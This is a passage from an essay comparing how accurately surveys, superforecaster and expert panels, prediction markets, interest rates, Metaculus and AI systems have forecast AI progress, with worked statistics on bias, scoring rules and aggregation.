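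Participants also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise the danger ratings of its models. It did so in all three categories that still existed at the end of the year. The median forecasts had been 65% for autonomy, 60% for cybersecurity and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Their Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters, but the last forecast was lowest because many participants doubted that a model could meaningfully help a beginner create such a threat.

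AI Digest recruited its 421 participants mostly through X and its newsletter, so they were not a sample of AI researchers. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Some had strong forecasting records, and all had chosen to enter a contest with a public leaderboard. By contrast, most of AI Impacts' respondents first saw the tasks in a short questionnaire. Differences in the participants, as well as in the questions, may therefore help explain the better results.

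The questions were easier in several ways, though. Each benchmark had a published score and a recent trend to extend, and scores couldn't rise above 100%. The forecasts also covered only one year, so a wrong guess about the speed of progress had little time to grow. If scores rise by 20 points a year and a forecaster expects 15, the error is 5 points after one year, but it would be 50 after ten on a measure without a ceiling. The outcomes were also easy to judge, whereas one of AI Impacts' tasks requires deciding whether a system explains its moves "in a way that feels concise and complete to a layman". Revenue was just as exact as the benchmarks, but it had no ceiling and was growing exponentially, and the forecasters were far off.

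People's accuracy over one year may also reveal little about the accuracy of their longer forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that participants' median date for HLMI was 2030 and that their benchmark forecasts were about right, which "would naively indicate" that HLMI is on course for 2030. But participants who expected HLMI after 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it sooner. Someone can predict next year's benchmark scores correctly and still misjudge how much more progress HLMI requires after machines do well on those benchmarks.

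## Panels of forecasters with proven records

AI Digest's survey was open to anyone, and AI Impacts invites people because they have published research. Other organisers choose people who have predicted elections and wars accurately, on the theory that these people will also predict AI accurately. If that is right, such a panel should make smaller private errors than a group of researchers, and it might not share the researchers' bias.

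### How people become superforecasters

*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) traces the idea of judging forecasters by their track records to the 1980s, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. They could not all be right, so their reputations were a poor guide to whose forecasts to believe. Most of today's superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, has since added people who did very well in its open online contest.

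One good year can be luck. If 3,000 people had equal skill, 60 of them would still finish in the top 2%, and the next year those 60 would on average do no better than the rest. But *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cites research by Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters stayed highly accurate over three consecutive years of tournaments. So at least part of their success was skill, though they showed it on short-term geopolitical questions, where they soon learned how accurate they had been.

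### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument to see whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds. They also hoped to learn whether people who forecast the next few years well hold particular views about the long run.

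By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four results in AI:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
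| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. The results were related, since better language models helped with all of them, so the implied chance is much higher. But it can't exceed the chance given to the least likely result, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. Four misses in the same direction could come from a lasting shared bias or from a single jump in language models' abilities that nobody foresaw.

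Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, which makes it less plausible that they were generally biased against technological progress. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air that year, their forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes, respectively, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. The participants' errors were thus correlated within each subject, but the direction of the errors differed between the two subjects.

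The climate results also cast some doubt on whether the experts did better on AI because they knew more. In both subjects the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and this made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Specialists may tend to be optimistic about their own field, which would have helped the AI experts because AI progressed faster than the superforecasters expected.

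Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Two groups can score alike because they make the same mistakes, so equal accuracy doesn't show how much bias they share. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

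Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual. An improvement of that size moves someone from the middle of the group to about the 84th percentile. This is close to the result from Simoiu and colleagues, whose crowds outperformed 85% of individuals over 20 questions. The individual forecasts must therefore have contained a good deal of error that the participants did not share, which the median removed.

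Even so, the median did not beat a rule that extended the current trend, and there was only weak evidence that it beat a forecast of no change. The institute explains that these rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of so many forecasts largely removed individual errors, so most of the remaining error was shared, and it was large enough to keep the median from beating the trend rule. This result pools every subject, so it does not show how the median compared with a trend line on AI alone.

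The organisers found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the risks facing humanity by 2100. With at most 169 people, a correlation weaker than about 0.15 would usually fail to reach statistical significance, and 38 questions give only an imprecise measure of skill, so the analysis could have missed a modest connection, though probably not a strong one. Keeping only the best scorers would therefore have produced roughly the same long-run forecasts as the whole group's, including any bias in them.

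A larger group gives a similar result for forecasts about AI. The institute had already scored 832 members of the public on 24 short-range questions before they answered its AI surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports correlations between −0.2 and 0.27 between these accuracy scores and the answers to the AI questions. Where accuracy was related to forecasts about specific uses of AI, such as driverless taxis and unsolved problems in mathematics, the more accurate people expected slower progress, which in mathematics put their forecasts further from what happened.

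### Who is on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, began in June 2025 and is designed to survey the same people about once a month for at least three years. Its 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The organisers looked for people policymakers would probably consult, such as highly cited authors and staff at leading laboratories. They also recruited 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

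The panelists have a stronger incentive to think carefully than AI Impacts' respondents do. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters $1,000, with extra prizes for accuracy. In the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes on five or six questions, and the median superforecaster spent 90. The organisers use scoring rules that reward honesty. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance expects a Brier score of 0.21 if they answer 30% and 0.25 if they answer 10%, and lower scores are better. But large prizes for the best scores could weaken the incentive to be honest, because an extreme forecast gives a better chance of coming first.

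Participation bias remains possible. Only about 280 of the roughly 4,000 experts in the organisers' sampling frame completed a survey, and the rest of the 339 respondents came mostly through referrals and similar routes. Among respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the invited group but only 8% of respondents. Giving under-represented groups more weight barely changed the results, but weighting can't correct for differences between the laboratory staff who answered and those who did not.

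In the first three surveys, experts and superforecasters gave statistically indistinguishable answers to 69% of the questions that had a clear direction of progress. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts did on 26% and more on 4%. Some gaps were wide. The median expert thought driverless cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the median superforecaster thought 8%. But superforecasters expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in 45% of the sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

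The organisers plan to repeat some questions every year. They first did so in spring 2026, with the question about AI's importance by 2040. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters changed over nine months from "technology of the decade", the level of credit cards, to "technology of the century". The superforecasters' mean rose about twice as much as the experts', which halved the gap between the groups.

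### Settling vague questions by agreement

The institute prefers to settle questions with published data. Where none exist, it plans to ask panelists on the settling date to estimate the current value, which it calls a nowcast. It may also reward some forecasts by comparing them with other panelists' forecasts, although no question in the first three surveys relied on this. The answer to the three-scenario question, which led to the dispute over vote shares and probabilities, depends on a future panel vote.

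Settling a question this way can hide a shared bias. If T is the true value, b₀ the panel's bias when it makes the forecast and b₁ its bias on the settling date, then

Measured error = (T + b₀) − (T + b₁) = b₀ − b₁

Scoring forecasts against the panel's own later estimates would not reveal a bias that the panel still had. Suppose AI assists with 30% of work hours in 2030, but most panelists forecast 20% and still believe the figure is 20% that year. A panelist who had correctly forecast 30% would get a bad score. Such errors are probably rare for quantities that people can observe, because judging the present is easier than predicting the future. The institute also cites earlier research in which combined expert estimates of this kind proved accurate in hindsight. The risk is greater for disputed concepts, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI).

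### The spring 2026 forecasts

In the survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, AGI counts as having arrived once more than half of the panel agrees that it exists. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

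The median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters assume that the panel reaches that agreement before 2100. The median member of each group gave this an 80% chance. Under the same assumption, the experts' median answers gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so without the assumption the experts' 50% date is closer to 2057. This estimate is rough because the medians for different questions may come from different people.

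These dates look late compared with 2047, the year AI Impacts' respondents gave for HLMI in 2023. HLMI includes physical tasks, and the panel had seen more than two further years of progress, so one would expect the panel's dates to be earlier. One likely reason they aren't is that the panel's question mentions "every" occupation, as the question about full automation of labor does. Panelists may also have allowed for years in which AGI exists but half of their colleagues still deny it.

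The survey also asked about the 80% time horizon, a measure whose forecasts can be settled without a vote. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a human expert takes to complete each of a set of software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation then fits a curve to each model's results to predict its chance of success on tasks of different lengths. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 80%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

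On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Measured in doublings, the increase from the survey's starting figure of 1.5 hours was nearly nine tenths of the growth the experts expected by December. Todd says the model reached this level in April, so the starting figure may have been out of date when many panelists answered.

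The panel's answers about an eight-hour horizon suggest that many experts expected a sudden slowdown. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December meant one doubling about every seven months. But the experts' median year for eight hours was 2030, which implies each later doubling would take 29 to 39 months. The superforecasters' median was 2028, or one doubling every 10 to 20 months. On this question and on AGI, the superforecasters now expected slightly faster progress than the experts.

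### What has happened since

Few of the panel's questions have reached their deadlines, but AI has already overtaken several of the forecasts:

| Question | When the panel answered | Median expert | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Summer 2025 | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems | November–December 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
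| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | August–September 2025 | 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Solved in September 2026 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress on the programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the level forecast for 2030 almost at once. The jump was less dramatic than the percentages suggest, because the set then in use had only 15 problems. A reader pointed out in a comment under the post that the top four earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems, while GPT-5.2 solved five.

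The mathematics forecast is more revealing because panelists explained their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports similar probabilities from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Many of the sceptics pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of another solution, from any source, would be about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The median expert gave almost the same probabilities for 2027 and 2030. The match may be a coincidence, but the panel's forecast up to 2030 added nothing to what someone could have worked out from the history of the prize.

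Some panelists had better information than others. Those who gave high probabilities often cited a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems. One panelist quoted a press article that identified the problem as Navier–Stokes, which AI later solved, though OpenAI published the solution. A tenth of the experts gave a chance of at least 44.5% by the end of 2027. The median is unaffected by how high such a minority's forecasts are, which is a disadvantage when the minority has noticed something relevant.

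One excuse for the low probabilities is that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. A solution published in September 2026, for example, can't win before September 2028. Many sceptics therefore considered the 2027 and 2030 deadlines almost impossible to meet, whatever AI could do. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, welcomed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as historic in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), but defended its "unhurried" evaluation. Panelists who had this timetable in mind gave answers that understate what they thought AI could do.

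The panel still did better than AI Impacts' respondents. Todd reports that in the December 2024 survey the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054, which was 28 years too late. Linear interpolation between the panel's probabilities for 2030 and 2040 gives a 50% chance by about 2037, which was about 11 years too late. The smaller error is not clear evidence of greater skill, because the panel answered eight months later and forecast an easier event, which required only substantial help from AI.

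### Todd's comparison of groups

The broadest comparison of forecasters is the one that Todd, a writer on AI and himself a member of the panel, published in October 2026. He started with the numbers in his own article of March 2025 and his answers to the panel's surveys. He then set these, and forecasts by other people, beside what had happened in the 18 months since the article. His ranking puts company leaders closest to the truth, AI experts next, and superforecasters and the public last. Some of the forecasts were:

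| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most forecasters: AI assists with 4% of work by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress: the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic earned about $65 billion |
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
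| Todd: 7% chance that AI solves a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027 | Solved in September 2026 |

By Todd's count, three of his five formal forecasts fell within his stated range and two predicted much slower progress than occurred. He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of benchmark scores in percentage points, but early gains are better measured as multiples, so a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to one from 10% to 20%. Many other forecasters may have made the same two mistakes, which would be enough to produce a shared bias even if they had no common prejudice about AI.

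The method's most serious weakness is that he scored many forecasts before their deadlines. If a quantity can only rise, a forecast of its year-end value can be proved too low by October 2026, but not too high. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies, which he thinks may be too optimistic, could not count as a miss until January. Early scoring makes a group of forecasters look more pessimistic than it was. He also chose which forecasts to include, and several depend on the same improvement in language models.

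Some individual comparisons are less clear than they look. Todd says he expected 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the dates in the panel's question were 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031. If his 32% was for 1 January 2026, he was only eight points too low, since the score was 40% at that time.

The figure for AI-assisted work has a different problem, which is that panelists were given a wrong starting level. The institute told them it was 2% in late 2024, but the researchers behind that estimate later revised it to about 4.1%. Panelists who answered 4% were therefore predicting that use would double. If the 5.7% comes from a comparable measurement, use actually grew by about 40%, so these panelists overestimated growth even though their forecast was too low. A wrong starting figure introduces the same error for everyone who reads the questionnaire, however good their record.

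### Outside forecasters or specialists

The way superforecasters are selected may give them a shared bias. Suppose a tournament has 100 questions about whether something dramatic will happen within a few months, and ten of the events occur. A person who always answers 10% has a Brier score of 0.09, and one who always answers 25% has 0.11. Lower scores are better, so the first is more likely to qualify. Now suppose both forecast ten advances in AI, of which six occur. The first scores 0.49 and the second 0.36, so the habit of expecting little change that helped the first forecaster qualify now makes their score worse. Real superforecasters do much more than repeat one number, so this is a conjecture about a tendency, but the 2022 results on AI fit it.

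Specialists did better on those questions, but knowing a subject did not reliably help people foresee what AI would do in it. One panelist, a mathematician, wrote in 2025 that current AI did not seem able to do the creative work a Millennium Prize problem requires. In June of that year, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute had said that AI was very far from saying "anything serious" about any of the problems. Both knew mathematics but had no special access to what the laboratories were about to do. Some panelists took Hassabis's remark seriously, which required no knowledge of mathematics.

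Superforecasters and experts have mostly erred in the same direction on AI, so the choice between them matters less than it might. Averaging their 2022 probabilities for the four AI results would have given about 17%, better than the superforecasters' figure and worse than the experts'. To cancel the rest of the error, an analyst would have needed people who overestimated the pace of progress, and in Todd's comparison the only such group was the leaders of AI companies. Adding a handful of them to the 339 experts would hardly have moved the median, so the analyst would have had to count them as a separate group and give it substantial weight at a time when most people thought they were exaggerating.

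## Prediction markets and forecasting platforms

Combining forecasts from several groups requires deciding how much weight to give each group. In a prediction market, traders set their own weight by choosing how much money to risk. A few traders who think everyone else expects too little progress can move the price a long way if they are willing to risk losing their stakes.

### How a price combines beliefs

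In a prediction market, traders can buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A trader who gives the event an 80% chance expects the contract to pay 80 cents on average, and so expects to profit by buying it for less. A trader who gives the event a 30% chance expects to profit by selling the contract for more than 30 cents. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until nobody wants to trade further.

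Where the price settles depends on how much each trader bets. Economists often assume that traders maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, which keeps them from staking everything on one contract. At a price q, a trader with wealth w and belief p then wants to hold this many contracts, where a negative number means selling:

w(p − q) / [q(1 − q)]

For every contract that someone buys, someone else sells one, so the holdings must add up to zero. That happens only if

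q = (sum of w × p) / (sum of w)

which is the average belief, weighted by wealth. Suppose Mia has $1,000 and gives the event 80%, while two other traders have $200 each and give it 40% and 30%. A survey would report a mean of 50%, but the price settles at 67 cents. If the event happens, Mia's share of the group's money rises from 71% to 85%, and if it doesn't, her share falls to 43%. Success therefore gives a trader more influence on the next price without anyone keeping records of accuracy. So does being rich for some unrelated reason.

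Traders in a prediction market can act on news within minutes, whereas a survey records each opinion once. But traders also see the price, which reflects everyone else's bets, so they are no more independent than the Zurich students who saw their group's average. A bias they all share distorts the price, as it would a survey's average. One unbiased person among 1,714 survey respondents would hardly move the median, and a market does better only if such a person has enough money to move the price.

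### Markets against scored polls

Pavel Atanasov and colleagues compared markets with polls in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). Over two seasons of a geopolitical tournament, they randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to forecast 261 events using one method or the other. People in the markets traded with one another, while those in the polls stated probabilities, alone or in teams. The organisers ranked market participants by earnings and poll participants by Brier score.

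In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the market after the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then recalibrated the result. The teams had up to 15 members, according to Penn Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets*. A market weights forecasts in roughly the same way through the money people bet, so the experiment suggests that the weighting matters more than the betting.

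The polls had their biggest advantage early in long-running questions. Forecasting high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is an extreme case of forecasting early on such a question, although even a long question in a two-season tournament is short by comparison.

The results describe ordinary forecasters, because the organisers moved superforecasters to a separate group after each season, as Atanasov explains in Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compares elite forecasters with the rest. The elite did much better in both markets and polls, although the other groups were three times as large. This advantage was far bigger than the difference between markets and polls, so whom the organisers recruit apparently matters more than whether those people bet or answer questions.

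Prices also leave out some of what traders know. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) found in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* that combining market prices with people's stated probabilities was significantly more accurate than using prices alone. One plausible reason is that a trader who has run out of money, or who thinks the price is too slightly wrong to be worth trading on, still has an opinion that the price doesn't reflect.

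### Why distant dates are hard for markets

A trader who bets on an event twenty years away has to leave the money on the exchange until then. At 4% interest, a dollar paid in twenty years is worth 1/1.04²⁰, or about 46 cents, today. A trader who is 60% sure of the event should therefore pay at most 27 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if it happens. Reading that price as a probability would understate the trader's estimate by 33 percentage points.

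The same discount applies to the other side of the bet. This trader gives a 40% chance that the event won't happen, so would pay at most 18 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it doesn't. The exchange needs to collect a full dollar from the two sides to pay the winner, but even a person certain that the event will happen and a person certain that it won't would pay only about 46 cents each. At 4%, nobody should hold a new contract to the end if it runs for more than about 18 years, however strongly people disagree. Some may still trade in the hope of selling at a better price next year, but they are then betting on other traders' opinions as much as on the event.

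An exchange can solve this problem by paying interest on the stakes. If the two sides together stake a dollar and it earns 4% a year, the winner collects $2.19 after twenty years, and a 60% chance of that is worth 60 cents today.

Interest does not help if the payout is worth less in the world being bet on. Winners can't spend their money if AI has killed everyone, and they would barely notice it if AI had made everyone rich. Say that a trader values a dollar in a world with such AI at v times a dollar in a world without it. Buying and selling are then equally attractive at

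q = pv / (pv + 1 − p)

That price is again 27 cents for a trader who is 60% sure and values the dollar a quarter as much. A reader could correct for the interest rate because it is public, but not for v, because it differs between traders and nobody observes it.

### Interest rates as a forecast

The bond market is enormous and does not depend on people's willingness to lock up money for a bet on AI. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed inferring expectations about AI from real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect AI to make them much richer soon, or to kill them, have little reason to save. They therefore save less and borrow more, which pushes real rates up.

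A standard equation makes the size of the effect clearer:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and people expect growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If they expect growth of 10%, it is 11%. A 3% yearly risk of extinction would add about another three points, because it has the same effect as impatience. If investors were sure that growth would jump from 2% to 10% in twenty years, a thirty-year bond would pay about 5.7%, the average of twenty years at 3% and ten at 11%. Chow and colleagues argued that long-term real rates were far too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI, friendly or not, within about thirty years.

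The main objection is that low interest rates reflect investors' expectations about AI only if investors have thought about it. Those who have can't easily correct for those who haven't. A bet on higher rates pays off only when other investors change their minds, so it never pays off if AI causes a catastrophe first. A far-sighted person can benefit immediately by borrowing at low rates and spending the money, but individual borrowers are too small to move the market. Rates also respond to government debt, ageing populations and many other factors, so even a sharp rise would be hard to attribute to AI.

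### What traders bet on

The best-known real-money contracts about artificial general intelligence (AGI) cover only a few years and depend on a company's announcement. The exchange Kalshi offers one that pays if OpenAI announces by a given date that it has achieved AGI. In spring 2026, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* listed it at 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. A few months earlier, The Information had reported prices of 11% to 15% on Kalshi and its rival Polymarket for an announcement in the following year. At the same time, traders on Manifold, which uses play money, gave AGI itself about even odds of arriving before 2036.

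The real-money figures look much more optimistic, but they concern whether OpenAI will announce AGI, not whether AGI will arrive. OpenAI could announce AGI when few others would agree, hold back because of investors or regulators, or reach AGI after another company. A trader who is sure that AGI will arrive in 2029 might therefore reasonably refuse to pay 44 cents for a contract on OpenAI announcing it.

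Few people correct the price if it is wrong. According to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*, Polymarket's version had attracted 504 traders and $78,000 in total by June 2026, about a fortieth of the amount bet on whether NVIDIA would be the world's largest company at the end of that month. With about $9,000 available to trade against, one determined person could move the price noticeably. Across all topics, Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) puts trading on Kalshi and Polymarket at billions of dollars a month, but roughly 90% of Kalshi's share is on sports.

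### Two questions about general AI

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem of locked-up money because its users don't bet any. They state probabilities or dates, can change them at any time, and receive scores once the outcome is known. As Alexander explains, the Metaculus Prediction for each question gives more weight to people who have been right before. But a forecast about 2040 isn't scored until 2040, so users have little to gain from keeping it up to date.

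Metaculus's two most popular AI questions ask when someone will publicly announce the first general AI system, but they differ in what the system has to do. For the easier question, a single system has to do well on the math section of the SAT, an American college entrance test, interpret ambiguous sentences and pass a version of the Turing test. It also has to explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. For the harder question, the system has to give expert-level answers in many subjects, succeed in programming interviews, assemble a model car and pass a two-hour Turing test. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the harder question's rules, notes that the Turing test judges may send images and audio as well as text.

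The forecasts in the table are for events that people casually call AGI:

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, spring 2026 | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | 44% before 2030 |
| Metaculus, easier question, July 2026 | One system passes a short list of tests | Median September 2027, middle half from September 2026 to November 2029 |
| Metaculus, harder question, July 2026 | One system passes a harder list, including a physical task | Median November 2030, middle half from March 2028 to October 2036 |
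| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work | Median 2050, if they agree before 2100 |

Metaculus counts about 1,800 forecasters on the easier question and 1,900 on the harder one. Their medians differ by three years because the questions use different tests. The panel's wording adds another two decades, though some of that gap may come from the panel consisting of different people. Resolution rules affect the forecast dates here, as question wording did in the AI Impacts surveys, but a platform publishes its rules in detail, so readers can see what the date refers to.

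Detailed rules can also make a question measure something other than what readers want to know. The easier question was still open in July 2026, when AI systems had perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a far harder test than the SAT. AI has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but that settles neither question, because a system has to pass every test on the list. The date therefore depends on whichever test AI passes last, which may be a video game that no laboratory has reason to care about.

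Another Metaculus question suggests that forecasters don't always keep their answers consistent. The median estimate of the time from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI is 28.1 months. Counting from September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for a system that can pass the harder list. Probably few forecasters had in mind a superintelligence that can't assemble a model car, though one is conceivable. Only 357 people answered this question, so the mismatch may come partly from who answered, and adding medians gives only an approximate date.

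The forecast dates have also changed a lot. Alexander reports that the date for the easier question fell from 2055 to 2033 after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, rose most of the way back for no good reason he could find, and fell again around April 2022. The last drop followed Google's paper on its PaLM model, which mainly confirmed an existing trend. ChatGPT and GPT-4 barely moved the date. Alexander also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, who thought that striking news often changes forecasts by prompting people to rethink the question. If so, many users revise at the same time in response to the same event, and their errors will be correlated.

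After the 2022 drop, The Decoder reported a median of January 2026 for the easier question. That month has passed, and the median is now 20 months later. The median for the harder question has moved earlier. It was April 2033 in a copy of the page saved by Longterm Wiki in February 2026, and it moved two and a half years closer in about five months. Both changes may be reasonable, since the older forecast for the easier question dates from about three years before the one for the harder question.

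### The record on AI questions

The AGI questions have no outcome yet, but Metaculus has settled many smaller questions about AI. Vasco Grilo, whose figures Alexander reports, compared the site's forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions with Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has happened in s of n past periods, the rule gives it a chance of (s + 1)/(n + 2) in the next one, so something that has not happened in eight years has a 10% chance in the ninth. The site's forecasts beat the rule by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on the 56 about AI. The second improvement is 70% as big as the first, though Alexander calls it about half as big. Forecasters evidently knew something about AI that the rule does not capture, though less than they knew about other subjects, unless the AI questions were harder.

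In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined the direction of forecasters' errors. Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation, had commissioned 111 questions with prizes in 2019, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. For each question, Prieto checked where the outcome fell within the range of values forecasters had thought possible. If the forecasters were unbiased, outcomes should fall in the upper half of that range about as often as in the lower half.

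Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and of the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out across all the questions, so the average hid the bias in each category, just as Levermore's count of successes hid the difference between language and robotics. Some of the overestimates have little bearing on AI, since one set of questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The underestimate of benchmark progress is more relevant, and Todd found that other forecasters erred in the same direction three years later.

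The forecasts beat an even spread of probability over the possible values about 70% of the time. An even spread scores zero, and the forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on the site. Prieto found no sign that accuracy depended on how far ahead people forecast or how many took part. Between 25 and 100 people answered each question, and with that many, a moderate correlation between their errors would leave almost no benefit from adding more people. On an earlier, smaller set of AI questions, a group of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety specialists averaged 1.77. Those questions were different and only 11 were of this type, but the higher score fits the finding that recruitment matters most.

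### AI systems as forecasters

Many of the newest forecasters are AI systems. A typical one is a language model inside a program that makes it search for evidence, break the question into parts and combine several attempts. The Forecasting Research Institute compares these systems with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test with two kinds of question. Dataset questions are about whether figures such as a share price will rise, and market questions come from platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket.

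In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were no longer reliably distinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The best system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't prove equal accuracy, and the institute says only that parity is likely. On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median.

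Good Judgment Inc., which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, objected in *Not So Fast*. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the institute adjusts statistically for the two-year gap but admits that the adjustment grows less reliable over time. The superforecasters mostly worked alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are a large part of their method. Some "market" questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, need little judgment about new situations. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would answer the first objection but not necessarily the others.

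The most serious objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price with each market question, and the answers of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a 0.994 correlation with those prices. Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market but by its own account relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters gave a cut a 100% probability, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s. The cut happened, but one correct forecast doesn't show that 100% was justified.

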